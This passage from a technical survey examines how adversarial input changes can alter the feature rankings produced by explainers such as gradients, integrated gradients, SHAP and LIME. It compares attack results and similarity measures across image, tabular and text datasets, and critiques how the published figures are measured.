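Chen and colleagues combine curvature with the margin between two features. Let $H_i$ be the row of the Hessian for feature $i$. The margin between features $i$ and $j$ at the altered input is its original value plus everything it gains or loses along the way:

$$h(x+\delta, i, j) = h(x, i, j) + \int_0^1 \big(H_i(x+t\delta) - H_j(x+t\delta)\big) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

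For $j$ to overtake $i$, the integral has to be negative and larger in size than the original margin. Its size cannot exceed the length of $\delta$ times the largest value of $\|H_i - H_j\|_2$ near the input. No pair can therefore change order as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \min_{i,j} \frac{h(x,i,j)}{\max_{x'} \|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|_2}$$

The bound depends on the difference between two features' curvatures, not on each feature's curvature separately. If both scores rise or fall by the same amount, their order stays the same.

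In the lender's model at (1, 1, 0), the margin between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.1. Their Hessian rows are (0, 0, −4) and (0, 0, 4), and the difference between the rows has length 8, so the safe radius for the pair is 0.1/8 = 0.0125. This radius is exact because the Hessian is constant. Raising $x_3$ alone by 0.0125 makes the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal, while the score S rises by only 0.0025. Raising $x_3$ further puts $x_2$ first. The pair $x_1$ and $x_3$ has a margin of 0.8 and a curvature difference of about 6.9, so its safe radius is about 0.115, nine times as large.

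The bound is conservative for most models. A logistic regression can never change its ranking, but the formula still gives it a finite radius. Chen and colleagues also state the result for all pairs of features, although a reader of a top-k list would notice only swaps across the cutoff. In the six-feature loan application with k = 3, income and education are 0.1 apart, but both are on the list. The smallest gap that can affect the list is the 0.3 between education and spouse.

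A more serious limitation of the bound is that, for ReLU networks, the integral also misses the jumps at kinks, so features can change order within the supposedly safe radius. Even for a smooth network, using the bound requires finding the largest curvature difference over a whole neighbourhood, which is much harder than computing the Hessian at one input.

### Does the margin predict the first flip?

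Chen and colleagues compared two measurements with the number of attack steps it took to cause the first flip in an explanation. The first, which they call thickness, is the average margin along the straight line from an input to an altered version of it, averaged again over several altered versions and over all pairs of one feature inside the top-k set and one outside. The second is the norm of the Hessian at the input. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the number of steps correlated 0.89 with thickness and 0.06 with the Hessian norm.

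The COMPAS model came from R2ET, their training method, which raises margins and lowers curvature. They report correlations for other models and datasets as well:

| Dataset and training | Thickness, attacked inputs | Thickness, random noise | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| Adult, curvature penalty | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Adult, R2ET | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
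| COMPAS, R2ET | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, R2ET | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| ADHD brain networks, R2ET | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| BP brain networks, R2ET | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

For the last three rows, they counted the steps until top-k overlap fell below 0.8, because almost every input had a flip at the first step.

The Hessian norm is a poor predictor of fragility in every row. Six of the seven correlations are positive, but they would be clearly negative if curvature alone made explanations fragile, because inputs with larger Hessians would flip sooner. One possible reason is that inputs with steep gradients tend to have both large margins and large Hessians. A large Hessian also doesn't make the order of two features fragile when their importance scores are far apart. If the coefficient of $x_2$ in the lender's model were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the Hessian would be the same, but the safe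 radius for the first two features would be 0.1 instead of 0.0125.

There are two reasons to discount the high correlations for thickness somewhat. The first column measures thickness using inputs altered by an attack, so the measure already depends on the attack whose outcome it is meant to predict. With random noise instead, the correlation drops to 0.31 on COMPAS and is slightly below that of the Hessian norm on BP. Thickness may also overlap with the outcome by definition. Chen and colleagues report dataset averages that all lie between 0.91 and 1, which would be odd for a difference between gradient scores. These values fit better with a variant that the paper also defines, the share of the path on which the higher-ranked feature stays ahead. If the experiments used that variant, thickness already reflects how early the order flips on the way to an attacked input. The margin still looks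 like a better guide than curvature alone, but 0.89 probably overstates how well it would predict fragility before an attack.

### Is the model or the explainer at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a saliency map correctly measures the model's sensitivity at one exact input, whether that input is clean or altered. They attribute the difference between the two maps to a change in the network's sensitivity, so they call the network fragile. The lender's model fits this account. At (1, 1, 0), a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the score more than the same increase in $x_2$, and after the attack the reverse is true. An explainer that ranked $x_1$ first for sensitivity at both inputs would be wrong at the altered one.

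*ExSum* (2022) makes a similar argument using a decision tree whose first split is on the second feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the model may use completely different features. Their correct explanations should therefore differ too, and *ExSum* concludes that robustness generally conflicts with correctness. It also acknowledges that such erratic behaviour makes a model harder to understand.

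In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) take the opposing view that an explanation has to stay roughly constant near an input to be valid there, since people want to apply it to similar cases. They measure stability by searching a small neighbourhood for the input with the largest change in explanation per unit of input change. For one photograph, the search found a nearly indistinguishable version that a network also classified as a bull mastiff, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the two saliency maps were very different.

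In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), the same researchers write that most explainers are not robust even when the model is. Much of the apparent contradiction with Ghorbani and colleagues comes from the word "robust". A model can have stable predictions and an unstable slope, and anyone who looks only at the predictions will then blame the explainer.

Some instability comes from the explainer. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that explainers such as LIME and SHAP often rely on random sampling, which can produce different explanations for the same input. The model cannot cause those differences. This criticism doesn't apply to a plain gradient, which uses no sampling.

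Smoothing the explanation can undo the change in ranking in some cases but not others. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original saliency maps of attacked images by computing them on a smoother copy of the network, without changing the network that made the predictions. Much of the instability in their experiments therefore came from fine bends in the network's function, which an explanation can leave out if it may describe a slightly different function. In the lender's model, smoothing by averaging gradients around an input has no effect. S is quadratic, so the average gradient over points spread evenly around an input equals the gradient at the input itself. The feature $x_2$ still overtakes $x_1$ when $x_3$ rises, because $x_3$ really does change how much the other two features matter.

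Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that whether an explainer should leave out the fine bends depends on its use. An engineer who wants to trace an output back to its inputs needs to see unstable influences, including background noise. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. Bove and colleagues add that users differ in which inputs they consider similar, and that a user who knows that very local explanations are less stable may not regard the instability as a failure.

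*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that robustness should help researchers find interpretations that accurately reflect a model's reasoning. Robustness alone can't be enough, because an explainer that lists the same three features for every applicant would withstand any attack but reveal nothing about the model.

Ghorbani and colleagues are right that the plain gradient scores are correct at both inputs, but that isn't enough to make a top-k list of them suitable for a loan applicant. The applicant will probably take "$x_1$ mattered most" to hold for similar applications too, and in the lender's model it is only certain to hold within a distance of 0.0125. The list doesn't show that the first two features' scores were just 0.1 apart, or that a small rise in the third feature would reverse their order.

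## How many of the top features are displaced?

In one published experiment, an attack on integrated gradients displaced 5% of the top features for a model trained on a table with 16 fields about criminal defendants. In another, an attack displaced 95% for a model that classified photographs from ImageNet. Neither model had any defence. The gap partly reflects real differences in fragility, but it also depends on the number of features, the length of the top-k list, the attacker's budget and how the experimenters measured the change.

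### Photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three explainers on 512 randomly sampled ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained classifier, labelled correctly. The explainers were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network to the pixels. For every image, they recorded the top 1,000 pixels, ran the top-k and mass-centre attacks for 300 steps each, and counted how many of those pixels stayed in the top 1,000. As a control, they changed every pixel by the full budget in a random direction.

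The control alone displaced most of the list. With a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, random noise left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, on average, for each of the three explainers. The two attacks displaced far more pixels than the noise did, and had similar effects to each other. Ghorbani and colleagues show these results as graphs. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, ran the attacks on SqueezeNet again, with 100 steps at a time, and give averages for integrated gradients:

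| Change to the image | Top 1,000 pixels kept |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 31% |
| Mass-centre attack | 9% |
| Top-k attack | 5% |

The fall from 100% to 31% happens without anyone searching for a harmful change, so only the further fall to 5% is due to the attacker.

The attack's effect varies widely between images, which the averages don't show. Kamath and colleagues show a few flower photographs, and the top-k attack left 4% of the top pixels in place in one photograph and 45% in another.

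### Tables, digits and brain networks

Chen and colleagues also attacked smaller inputs. Their tabular datasets are Adult (census records), Bank (a bank's marketing records) and COMPAS, and the models are small two-layer networks. For MNIST and the two sets of brain networks, ADHD and BP, the model compares two inputs and predicts whether they belong to the same class. The table gives top-k overlap for undefended models under both ERAttack, which lowers the margins, and the attack that maximises the squared distance between attributions. The table omits a set of medical scans, for which Chen and colleagues explain internal neurons instead of input features.

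| Dataset | Features | k | Overlap by chance | Squared-distance attack | ERAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 8 | 29% | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| Bank | 18 | 8 | 44% | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| COMPAS | 16 | 8 | 50% | 99.7% | 84.2% |
| MNIST | 784 | 50 | 6% | 64.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 50 | 5% | 68.3% | 66.5% |
| ADHD | 6,555 | 50 | 0.8% | 81.1% | 45.5% |
| BP | 3,240 | 50 | 1.5% | 88.9% | 69.4% |

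How stable the top features appear can depend on the attack used. A tester who ran only the squared-distance attack on COMPAS would conclude that the top eight features are almost perfectly stable. On the ADHD networks, that attack left about 41 of the top 50 features in place, while ERAttack left 23. On Adult and CIFAR-10, the two attacks displaced nearly the same number of top features.

The chance column is not in the paper, but the table's results are misleading without it. If an explainer picked k of the n features at random, each of the original top features would have a k/n probability of being picked, so the expected overlap is k/n. On COMPAS, where the list holds half of all the features, an explanation unrelated to the original would still score 50% on average.

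An overlap of 84.2% on COMPAS means that the attack replaced about 1.3 of the eight features. An unrelated list would replace four. The attack therefore got about a third of the way to an unrelated list, which sounds more serious than a loss of 16%. One can put all the datasets on the same scale by setting chance to 0 and a perfect match to 1:

$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

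Under ERAttack, the corrected figure is 0.68 for COMPAS, 0.69 for Bank and 0.69 for BP. The raw figures made COMPAS and Bank look much more stable than the brain networks, but most of that difference came from the length of the list. Adult remains the most stable at 0.83 and ADHD the least at 0.45. The correction hardly matters for the photographs, because ImageNet images in Kamath and colleagues' experiments have 227 by 227 pixels, so two unrelated lists of 1,000 would share about 19 pixels, or 2%.

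The overlap expected by chance is a reference point, but an attack could in principle push the overlap below it. All seven datasets have at least twice as many features as the list has places, so the whole list could be replaced.

Other differences between the rows are harder to correct for. On the tabular data, the attack took up to 1,000 steps of size 0.001. On CIFAR-10 it took up to 100 steps of size 0.05, so it could move the input five times as far in total. The value of k for the images is also uncertain, because the paper lists it as 50 alongside the results but 100 in the settings. If k was 100, chance overlap would be 13% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

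Some of the models also predict poorly. Their AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.64 on Bank and 0.69 on BP, where guessing would give 0.5. The ADHD model, whose explanations lost the most features, reached 0.76. Chen and colleagues also convert the tabular fields, some of them text, into binary and other numerical features, so an attack could produce a record that no real person could have, for example by moving a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 0.1.

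### Comparing explainers

Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of their three explainers to attack. Chen and colleagues' results for undefended models show no such consistent winner. These are the overlaps under ERAttack:

| Dataset | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
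| MNIST | 59.0% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 39.0% | 56.9% |
| BP | 69.4% | 59.6% | 60.8% |

For the brain networks, the first column reports results for the gradient multiplied by the input. Integrated gradients kept 24 points more of the list than the plain gradient on MNIST, but 16 points less on Adult. SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient on MNIST and all three tabular datasets, but worse on both sets of brain networks. Chen and colleagues say that the two averaging methods generally make explanations more robust. Each method did so in four of the six rows, but this doesn't help someone choose an explainer for a new dataset.

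The baseline may help explain the result on Adult. Chen and colleagues set it to zero, so a yes-or-no feature with the value 0 equals its baseline and gets a score of 0, however strongly the model depends on it. If a record has fewer than eight nonzero features, features with tied scores of 0 fill the last places on the list, and a tiny change to the input can reorder them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bank and COMPAS went through the same conversion and integrated gradients did better there than the plain gradient.

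The ranking of explainers isn't fixed under random noise either. Kamath and colleagues added noise to ImageNet photographs and explained the predictions of ResNet-50, a larger classifier than SqueezeNet. The plain gradient kept 38% of the top 1,000 pixels, DeepLIFT 29% and integrated gradients 26%. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn, kept only 10%. On MNIST, with a small network and the top 100 pixels, integrated gradients kept more than the plain gradient, 70% compared with 65%. Stability therefore seems to depend on the combination of explainer, model and data, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another.

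### Correlating the whole ranking

Many papers report a rank correlation alongside top-k overlap. Spearman's correlation compares each feature's rank before and after the change. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of features. It takes the number of pairs that keep their order, subtracts the number that swap, and divides by the number of all pairs:

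$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs kept} - \text{pairs swapped}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The formulas for $\rho$ and $\tau$ don't contain k, so their values don't depend on whether a swap crosses the cutoff. In the six-feature loan application, moving 0.2 from education to spouse changes which features are in the top three, while moving 0.4 from savings to income only reorders them. Each change swaps one pair of neighbours in the ranking, so in both cases $\rho$ is 0.94 and $\tau$ is 0.87.

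The problem grows with the size of the input. If the top 1,000 pixels of a 51,529-pixel image swap ranks, in order, with the next 1,000, top-k overlap falls to zero, but Spearman's correlation is still 0.9999 because the other 49,529 pixels keep their ranks. The top of the ranking can also hold steady while the rest is reshuffled. With random noise and integrated gradients, Kamath and colleagues measured an overlap of 75% and a Spearman correlation of 0.53 on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, the overlap was lower (54%) and the correlation higher (0.68). Overlap is the better measure for anyone who reads only the top of an explanation.

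### When the map shifts by one pixel

On images, top-k overlap can be low even when two maps look alike. Suppose the top pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide, and an attack moves the line one pixel to the right. The overlap is zero, but a person would see the same line in the same place. Ghorbani and colleagues saw a similar effect in their control, where random noise displaced over 70% of the top pixels but did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

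Kamath and colleagues argue that overlap makes explanations look more fragile than they are, and that even random noise then passes for a strong attack. They propose a measure called LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), which counts near misses as hits. Let $S$ be the original top-k set and $T$ the set after the change, and let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of some pixel in $S$. The measure has two versions:

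$$\text{LENS-precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

LENS-precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. LENS-recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary overlap. Each pixel's neighbourhood is a 3 by 3 square when $w = 1$ and a 7 by 7 square when $w = 3$.

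They applied it to integrated gradients on networks with no defence:

| Dataset and change | w | Overlap | LENS-precision | LENS-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top-k attack | 1 | 46% | 94% | 62% |
| Fashion-MNIST, top-k attack | 1 | 38% | 94% | 91% |
| Flower photographs, top-k attack | 2 | 18% | 51% | 41% |
| ImageNet, top-k attack | 3 | 5% | 32% | 28% |
| ImageNet, random noise | 3 | 31% | 85% | 85% |

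On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, overlap was near 40%, but LENS-precision was above 90%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the attack makes mostly local changes on these datasets. The Fashion-MNIST figures support this conclusion, but on MNIST the two versions of the measure give different results. Almost every original top pixel has a new one next to it, but 38% of the new top pixels are not next to any original one, so the attack has also highlighted new parts of the picture.

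The criticism applies much more to random noise than to the top-k attack on ImageNet. A tolerance of three pixels in every direction raises the score for noise from 31% to 85%, so most of the displaced pixels had moved only a short way. The score for the attack is still about 30% with the same tolerance, so its effect on photographs is real by either measure.

LENS needs a correction for chance even more than overlap does, so a LENS score does not mean the same thing as an equal overlap score. If both lists were 1,000 random pixels from an ImageNet picture, the 7 by 7 neighbourhoods would cover enough of it to make LENS about 62%. For 100 random pixels on MNIST with $w = 1$, it would be about 71%. Real top pixels cluster, which reduces the area their neighbourhoods cover, so the right reference value varies from image to image.

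The same objection applies more strongly to a second proposal by Kamath and colleagues, which is to choose top pixels so that no two are close together, spreading the list over more of the object. On one flower photograph, this and a tolerance of two pixels together raised the score from 14% to 95%. But 1,000 neighbourhoods of that size contain 25,000 pixels, counting overlaps, and the picture has only 16,384. With spread-out pixels, the measure seems to barely distinguish the top-k attack from random noise. On flower photographs, this version of LENS-recall averaged 95% after the attack and 97% after random noise, while plain overlap averaged 18% and 82%.

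High LENS scores also arise because the top-k attack doesn't need to move the map far. It succeeds as soon as the original pixels drop off the list, even if their neighbours replace them. Kamath and colleagues tried to attack LENS-precision directly, but their attack was weaker than the original by both measures. They infer that attacking such measures may take fundamentally different ideas. The 94% figure estimates how much one particular attack leaves in place, and a better one might leave less.

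The argument doesn't work for named features. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same part of an object, but the order of columns in a table is arbitrary. In the loan application, the columns are savings, income, education, spouse, race and age. In version A, spouse replaces income among the top three. With $w = 1$, LENS gives a perfect score, because income is next to savings and spouse is next to education. Moving the spouse column to the end of the table would lower LENS-recall to 2/3, even though the applicant and the explanation would be the same. A tolerant measure for tables would need a list of features that mean nearly the same thing, such as gross and net income, so that it doesn't treat "income" and "spouse" as interchangeable reasons.

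### Do people notice?

Whether a change in a saliency map matters depends partly on what people see in the map. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) observes that researchers have mostly evaluated saliency maps with simulated measures and rarely with human subjects. It calls for user studies to find out whether a problem is noticeable, and warns that simple true-or-false questions are often not sensitive enough to detect an effect.

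Kamath and colleagues ran a small survey. Participants saw a flower photograph with two maps from integrated gradients, one for the original image and one for an attacked or noisy version, without being told which was which. They could answer that both maps explain the image well and are similar, that both explain it well but are dissimilar, that only one of them does (two options), or that neither does. The results for three questions were:

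| Change to the image | Top 1,000 pixels kept | LENS-precision (w = 3) | Preferred only the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack | 34% | 93% | 30% |
| Top-k attack | 8% | 52% | 19% |
| Random noise | 36% | 80% | 6% |

The percentages exclude people who rejected both maps. Kamath and colleagues count everyone who did not choose only the original as agreeing with LENS, which gives agreement rates of 70%, 81% and 94%.

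That grouping is too generous because it includes people who said the maps were dissimilar, and people who preferred the attacked map and called the other one different. Both groups noticed the change, so the survey can't be used to tell how many participants failed to see a difference, which is what a tolerant measure is meant to capture. The second row also fits their interpretation poorly. LENS-precision fell to 52% there, yet more people "agreed" with it than in the first row, where it was 93%. The samples also seem to have been small, since the percentages match 19 and 22 people out of 27, and 29 out of 31.

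The survey does show that most participants did not single out the original map as the better explanation. Kamath and colleagues take this as a sign that overlap exaggerates the damage. But it could also help an attacker, because a reader who finds the altered map just as convincing has no reason to suspect it. Which interpretation is right depends on how the reader uses the map. If highlighted pixels move from one petal to another, it matters little to someone who wants to know whether the model looked at the flower, but a similar shift could matter a great deal to a clinician who uses the map to place a biopsy needle.

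### Newer models

SqueezeNet dates from 2016, and most later experiments also used small classifiers. Two newer papers attack vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, but neither reports plain top-k overlap.

*eXIAA* compares a vision transformer, ViT-B16, with ResNet-18, an older kind of image classifier, on ImageNet. The attack takes a second image from the class that the model considers second most likely (perhaps cat for a photograph of a dog) and blends that image's top pixels into the original with a weight of 3% to 15%. The attacker needs the model's predictions and explanations but no gradients. The attack changed explanations from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a variant of SHAP more than Gaussian noise of comparable strength did, and it had more effect on the transformer than on ResNet-18. The paper measures the total absolute change in the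 scores as a percentage of the original total. As the loan example showed, this change can grow while the list of top features stays the same, so these results don't establish how many top features the attack displaced.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) test CLIP, a family of models that place images and texts in a shared space so that a picture lies close to its description. The explanation is a heatmap showing how similar each patch of the image is to a given text. Their attack, X-Shift, uses gradients to make patches resemble a different text that the attacker chooses, while a penalty keeps the prediction the same. In one example, the model still predicts "bench", but the heatmap shifts from the bench to the background.

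They report intersection over union, which divides the number of patches on both lists by the number on either. When the lists are equally long, a value of $r$ corresponds to an overlap of $2r/(1+r)$. Averages over three CLIP models of different sizes convert only approximately:

| Dataset | Intersection over union | Approximate overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
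| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

No predicted probability changed by more than 0.004. The displacement is far smaller than the 95% on SqueezeNet, but the heatmaps are much coarser, with 49 patches instead of tens of thousands of pixels. A shift of one patch moves the highlight by a seventh of the picture's width, so losing 30% of the top patches is a more visible change than losing 30% of the top pixels. The overlap expected by chance is also higher, and would be 20% for a list of ten patches.

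Changes computed on one CLIP model also affected others. Babadi and Karimipour computed changes on the model with the largest patches and applied them to the biggest model. Intersection over union was 0.63, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 when they attacked each model directly. This test compared heatmaps for the attacker's chosen text, which a user who asks why the model predicted "bench" would not normally see. Their main results do not include a random-noise comparison, so they do not show how much of the displacement noise alone would cause. CLIP dates from 2021, and neither paper attacks a model that generates text.

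## Can explainers that only query the model be attacked?

An attacker can change the rankings of LIME, kernel SHAP and other query-only explainers by trial and error. The attacker alters the input, reruns the explainer, and keeps the alteration if the top features have changed. This needs no gradients, so it also works for an attacker who sees only the model's outputs. It is slower than a gradient-based attack, and its success is harder to judge because these explainers use random sampling, so their rankings can vary between runs on the same input.

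### Trying one change at a time

The lender's three-feature model is small enough to attack this way by hand. Suppose that the explainer is SHAP and that it sets missing features to zero. Three features have only eight combinations of present and missing, so eight outputs of the model give the Shapley values exactly. The Shapley rule splits each product of two features evenly between them:

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 2x_1x_3, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.9\,x_2 + 2x_2x_3, \qquad \phi_3 = 0.2\,x_3 + 2x_3(x_2 - x_1)$$

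At the clean input (1, 1, 0), the scores are 1, 0.9 and 0, so $x_1$ ranks first. An attacker who doesn't know the formula can try raising and lowering each feature by 0.05, which takes six trials and at most 48 queries. Five of the trials leave $x_1$ first. The sixth, raising $x_3$ to 0.05, changes the scores to 0.9, 1.0 and 0.01, which puts $x_2$ first, and the lender still approves the application with a score of 1.91. Any rise in $x_3$ above 0.025 is enough to change the top feature, while the threshold for the plain gradient is 0.0125.

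The number of queries an attack needs grows quickly with the size of the input. A common implementation of LIME for text queries the model on 5,000 altered copies by default. At that rate, trying one change to each feature of a 28-column table would take 140,000 queries per step. LIME also draws its copies at random, so sampling noise can hide the effect of a very small change.

An attacker cannot make very small changes to text, such as adding 0.01 to a word. They have to replace the word with another, which may change the sentence's meaning or make it ungrammatical. The perturbation budget is therefore a limit on the number of replaced words. The attacker can also succeed trivially by replacing the top word itself. If they change "pain" to "agony", "pain" leaves the top-k list only because it is no longer in the text.

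### How XAIFooler chooses its words

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) introduced XAIFooler, an attack on LIME's explanations of text classifiers. It searches for word replacements that make a document's explanation as different as possible from the original explanation, under four conditions. The predicted label must stay the same, the new text must stay close in meaning to the old text, the number of replaced words must stay below a limit, and the original top k words must remain in the explanation. The last condition rules out the trivial attack on "pain".

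The search has two steps.

1. Set aside the top k words and all stopwords (such as "the" and "of"). Delete each remaining word in turn, record how much the prediction changes, and sort the words so that those with the largest effect come first.
2. Go through the sorted words. For each one, collect replacements that have the same part of speech and a similar meaning, according to a set of word vectors. Run LIME on each resulting text, and keep a replacement if it lowers the similarity of the explanations further and meets all the conditions.

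In one example, a patient describes a rash and joint pain. XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently", and the word "joint" fell from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking. The model's diagnosis was peptic ulcers, which is odd for those symptoms, but the attack only requires that the diagnosis stay the same, and it did.

The search is slow because LIME has to run for every candidate. On one graphics card, an attack on a short text averaged 189 seconds with the smallest of three models, and an attack on a film review averaged 565 seconds with another.

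### Rank-biased overlap

A search of this kind needs a measure of similarity that responds to small movements in the ranking. Top-k overlap is too coarse: when Burger and colleagues shuffled a list of 50 features 50,000 times, more than half of the shuffles shared nothing with the original top five, so overlap could not tell them apart. They use rank-biased overlap (RBO) instead, which compares the two lists at every depth and gives the most weight to the shallow ones. A companion paper, Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, gives the version for lists of length $n$, which is equivalent to

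$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1} A_d \;+\; p^{\,n} A_n$$

$A_d$ is the share of the first $d$ items that the two lists have in common. The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top of the lists. Identical lists score 1.

The loan application's top three features, in order, are savings, income and education. With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 3$, the three depths have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the last term adds another 0.125 to the third. The result is $0.5A_1 + 0.25A_2 + 0.25A_3$.

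| New list | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ | RBO | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, education | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 3/3 |
| Savings, education, income | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.875 | 3/3 |
| Savings, income, spouse | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.917 | 2/3 |

Swapping savings and income lowers the RBO score far more than any other change, although the applicant would still see the same three reasons. Adding spouse to the list, which is the goal of a top-k attack, barely lowers the score.

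Full-length rankings have the same problem for every value of $p$. Swapping first and second place lowers RBO by $1-p$, while swapping third and fourth lowers it by only $p^2(1-p)/3$. An attack guided by RBO will therefore often reorder the top words when it could have pushed one of them off the list. Burger and colleagues set $p$ to 0.75 for long texts and to 0.49 and 0.32 for shorter ones, which concentrates the search on the first few places.

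### How much of the change is LIME's own noise?

LIME removes words at random, so a second run removes different words and can produce a different ranking for the same text. An attack on LIME therefore succeeds only to the extent that it changes the ranking more than a second run would.

Burger and colleagues measured this noise before running any attacks. They varied the number of altered copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the resulting explanations with those from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for the shortest texts, 84% for medium ones and 71.5% for film reviews. They criticise an earlier attack on LIME for using only 500 copies, which makes explanations look much less stable than they are at normal settings.

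The tests of XAIFooler used film reviews (230 words on average), descriptions of symptoms (29 words) and short texts labelled for gender bias (11 words). The classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three language models from 2018 and 2019. One baseline left the text unchanged to measure only LIME's noise. Another replaced random words with random neighbours, and a third ran the XAIFooler search with L2 distance in place of RBO. The table gives the share of the top k words that stayed in the top k, averaged over the three models.

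| Texts | k | No change | Random words | L2 distance | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 83% | 81% | 74% | 71% |
| Gender bias | 2 | 90% | 75% | 71% | 73% |

XAIFooler removed slightly more top words than noise did on all three datasets. The difference was about half a word out of five on film reviews, and a third of a word out of three or two on the others. On the gender-bias texts, random substitution did nearly as well as XAIFooler, and the search with L2 distance did slightly better. Part of the reason may be that the attack could replace at least three words in any text, which is more than a quarter of an 11-word text.

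Even these small differences are uncertain. A fourth baseline, designed to shift the centre of the importance scores, left 86% to 90% of the top words in place. On film reviews and symptoms, that is more than stayed in place when the text didn't change. Replacing words shouldn't make LIME steadier, so the figures are probably off by a few percentage points.

The attack looks stronger by the paper's other measures. On film reviews, the change in the top words' rank positions rose from 5.5 with noise alone to 11.5 under attack. Burger and colleagues report that, across all datasets and models, this measure rose by an average of 128%, while top-k overlap fell by only about 15%. We would expect this difference because the search is guided by RBO, which rewards reordering near the top, and because a word that does leave the list can drop many places.

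The search could also count noise as success. On the gender-bias texts, LIME's two-word list loses 0.2 words on average between runs, so about one run in five loses a word. If an attacker tried 20 replacements that had no real effect, there would be a 99% chance that at least one appeared to displace a top word, provided that each run drew fresh samples. Rerunning LIME several times on the final text would address this, but the published algorithm returns the winning explanation from the search without this step.

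One of the paper's comparisons suggests that this problem had a limited effect on overlap. When the attack went through the words in random order but kept the best replacements, 79% of the top words stayed, the same as when it also chose the replacements at random. If picking the best of many noisy explanations had a large effect, fewer top words would have stayed when the attack kept the best replacements. Only the full method, which also sorts the words by their effect on the prediction, lowered the share to 73%.

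The altered texts stayed close to the originals in meaning, with a similarity of about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is identical, but they were less natural. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, roughly doubled on the film reviews and gender-bias texts and nearly quadrupled on the symptom descriptions. A careful reader might notice the odd wording.

### Success depends on the measure

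XAIFooler's results are averages, but an attacker usually wants to know whether an attack on one document succeeded. Deciding that requires a threshold, such as the new explanation being at most 50% similar to the old one. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the verdict depends on the similarity measure. It ran the XAIFooler search on DistilBERT with nine measures and four thresholds, using batches of 50 texts. It left out the film reviews, which would have taken about 125 days to compute.

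The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at the strictest threshold (30% similarity) and the most lenient (60%). The Jaccard index is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and Spearman's footrule is the total number of places the words have moved.

| Measure | Gender bias, 30% | Gender bias, 60% | Symptoms, 30% | Symptoms, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
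| Spearman's footrule | 14% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 2% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 12% | 40% | 6% | 24% |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0% | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| Jaccard, weighted by importance | 0% | 5% | 0% | 14% |

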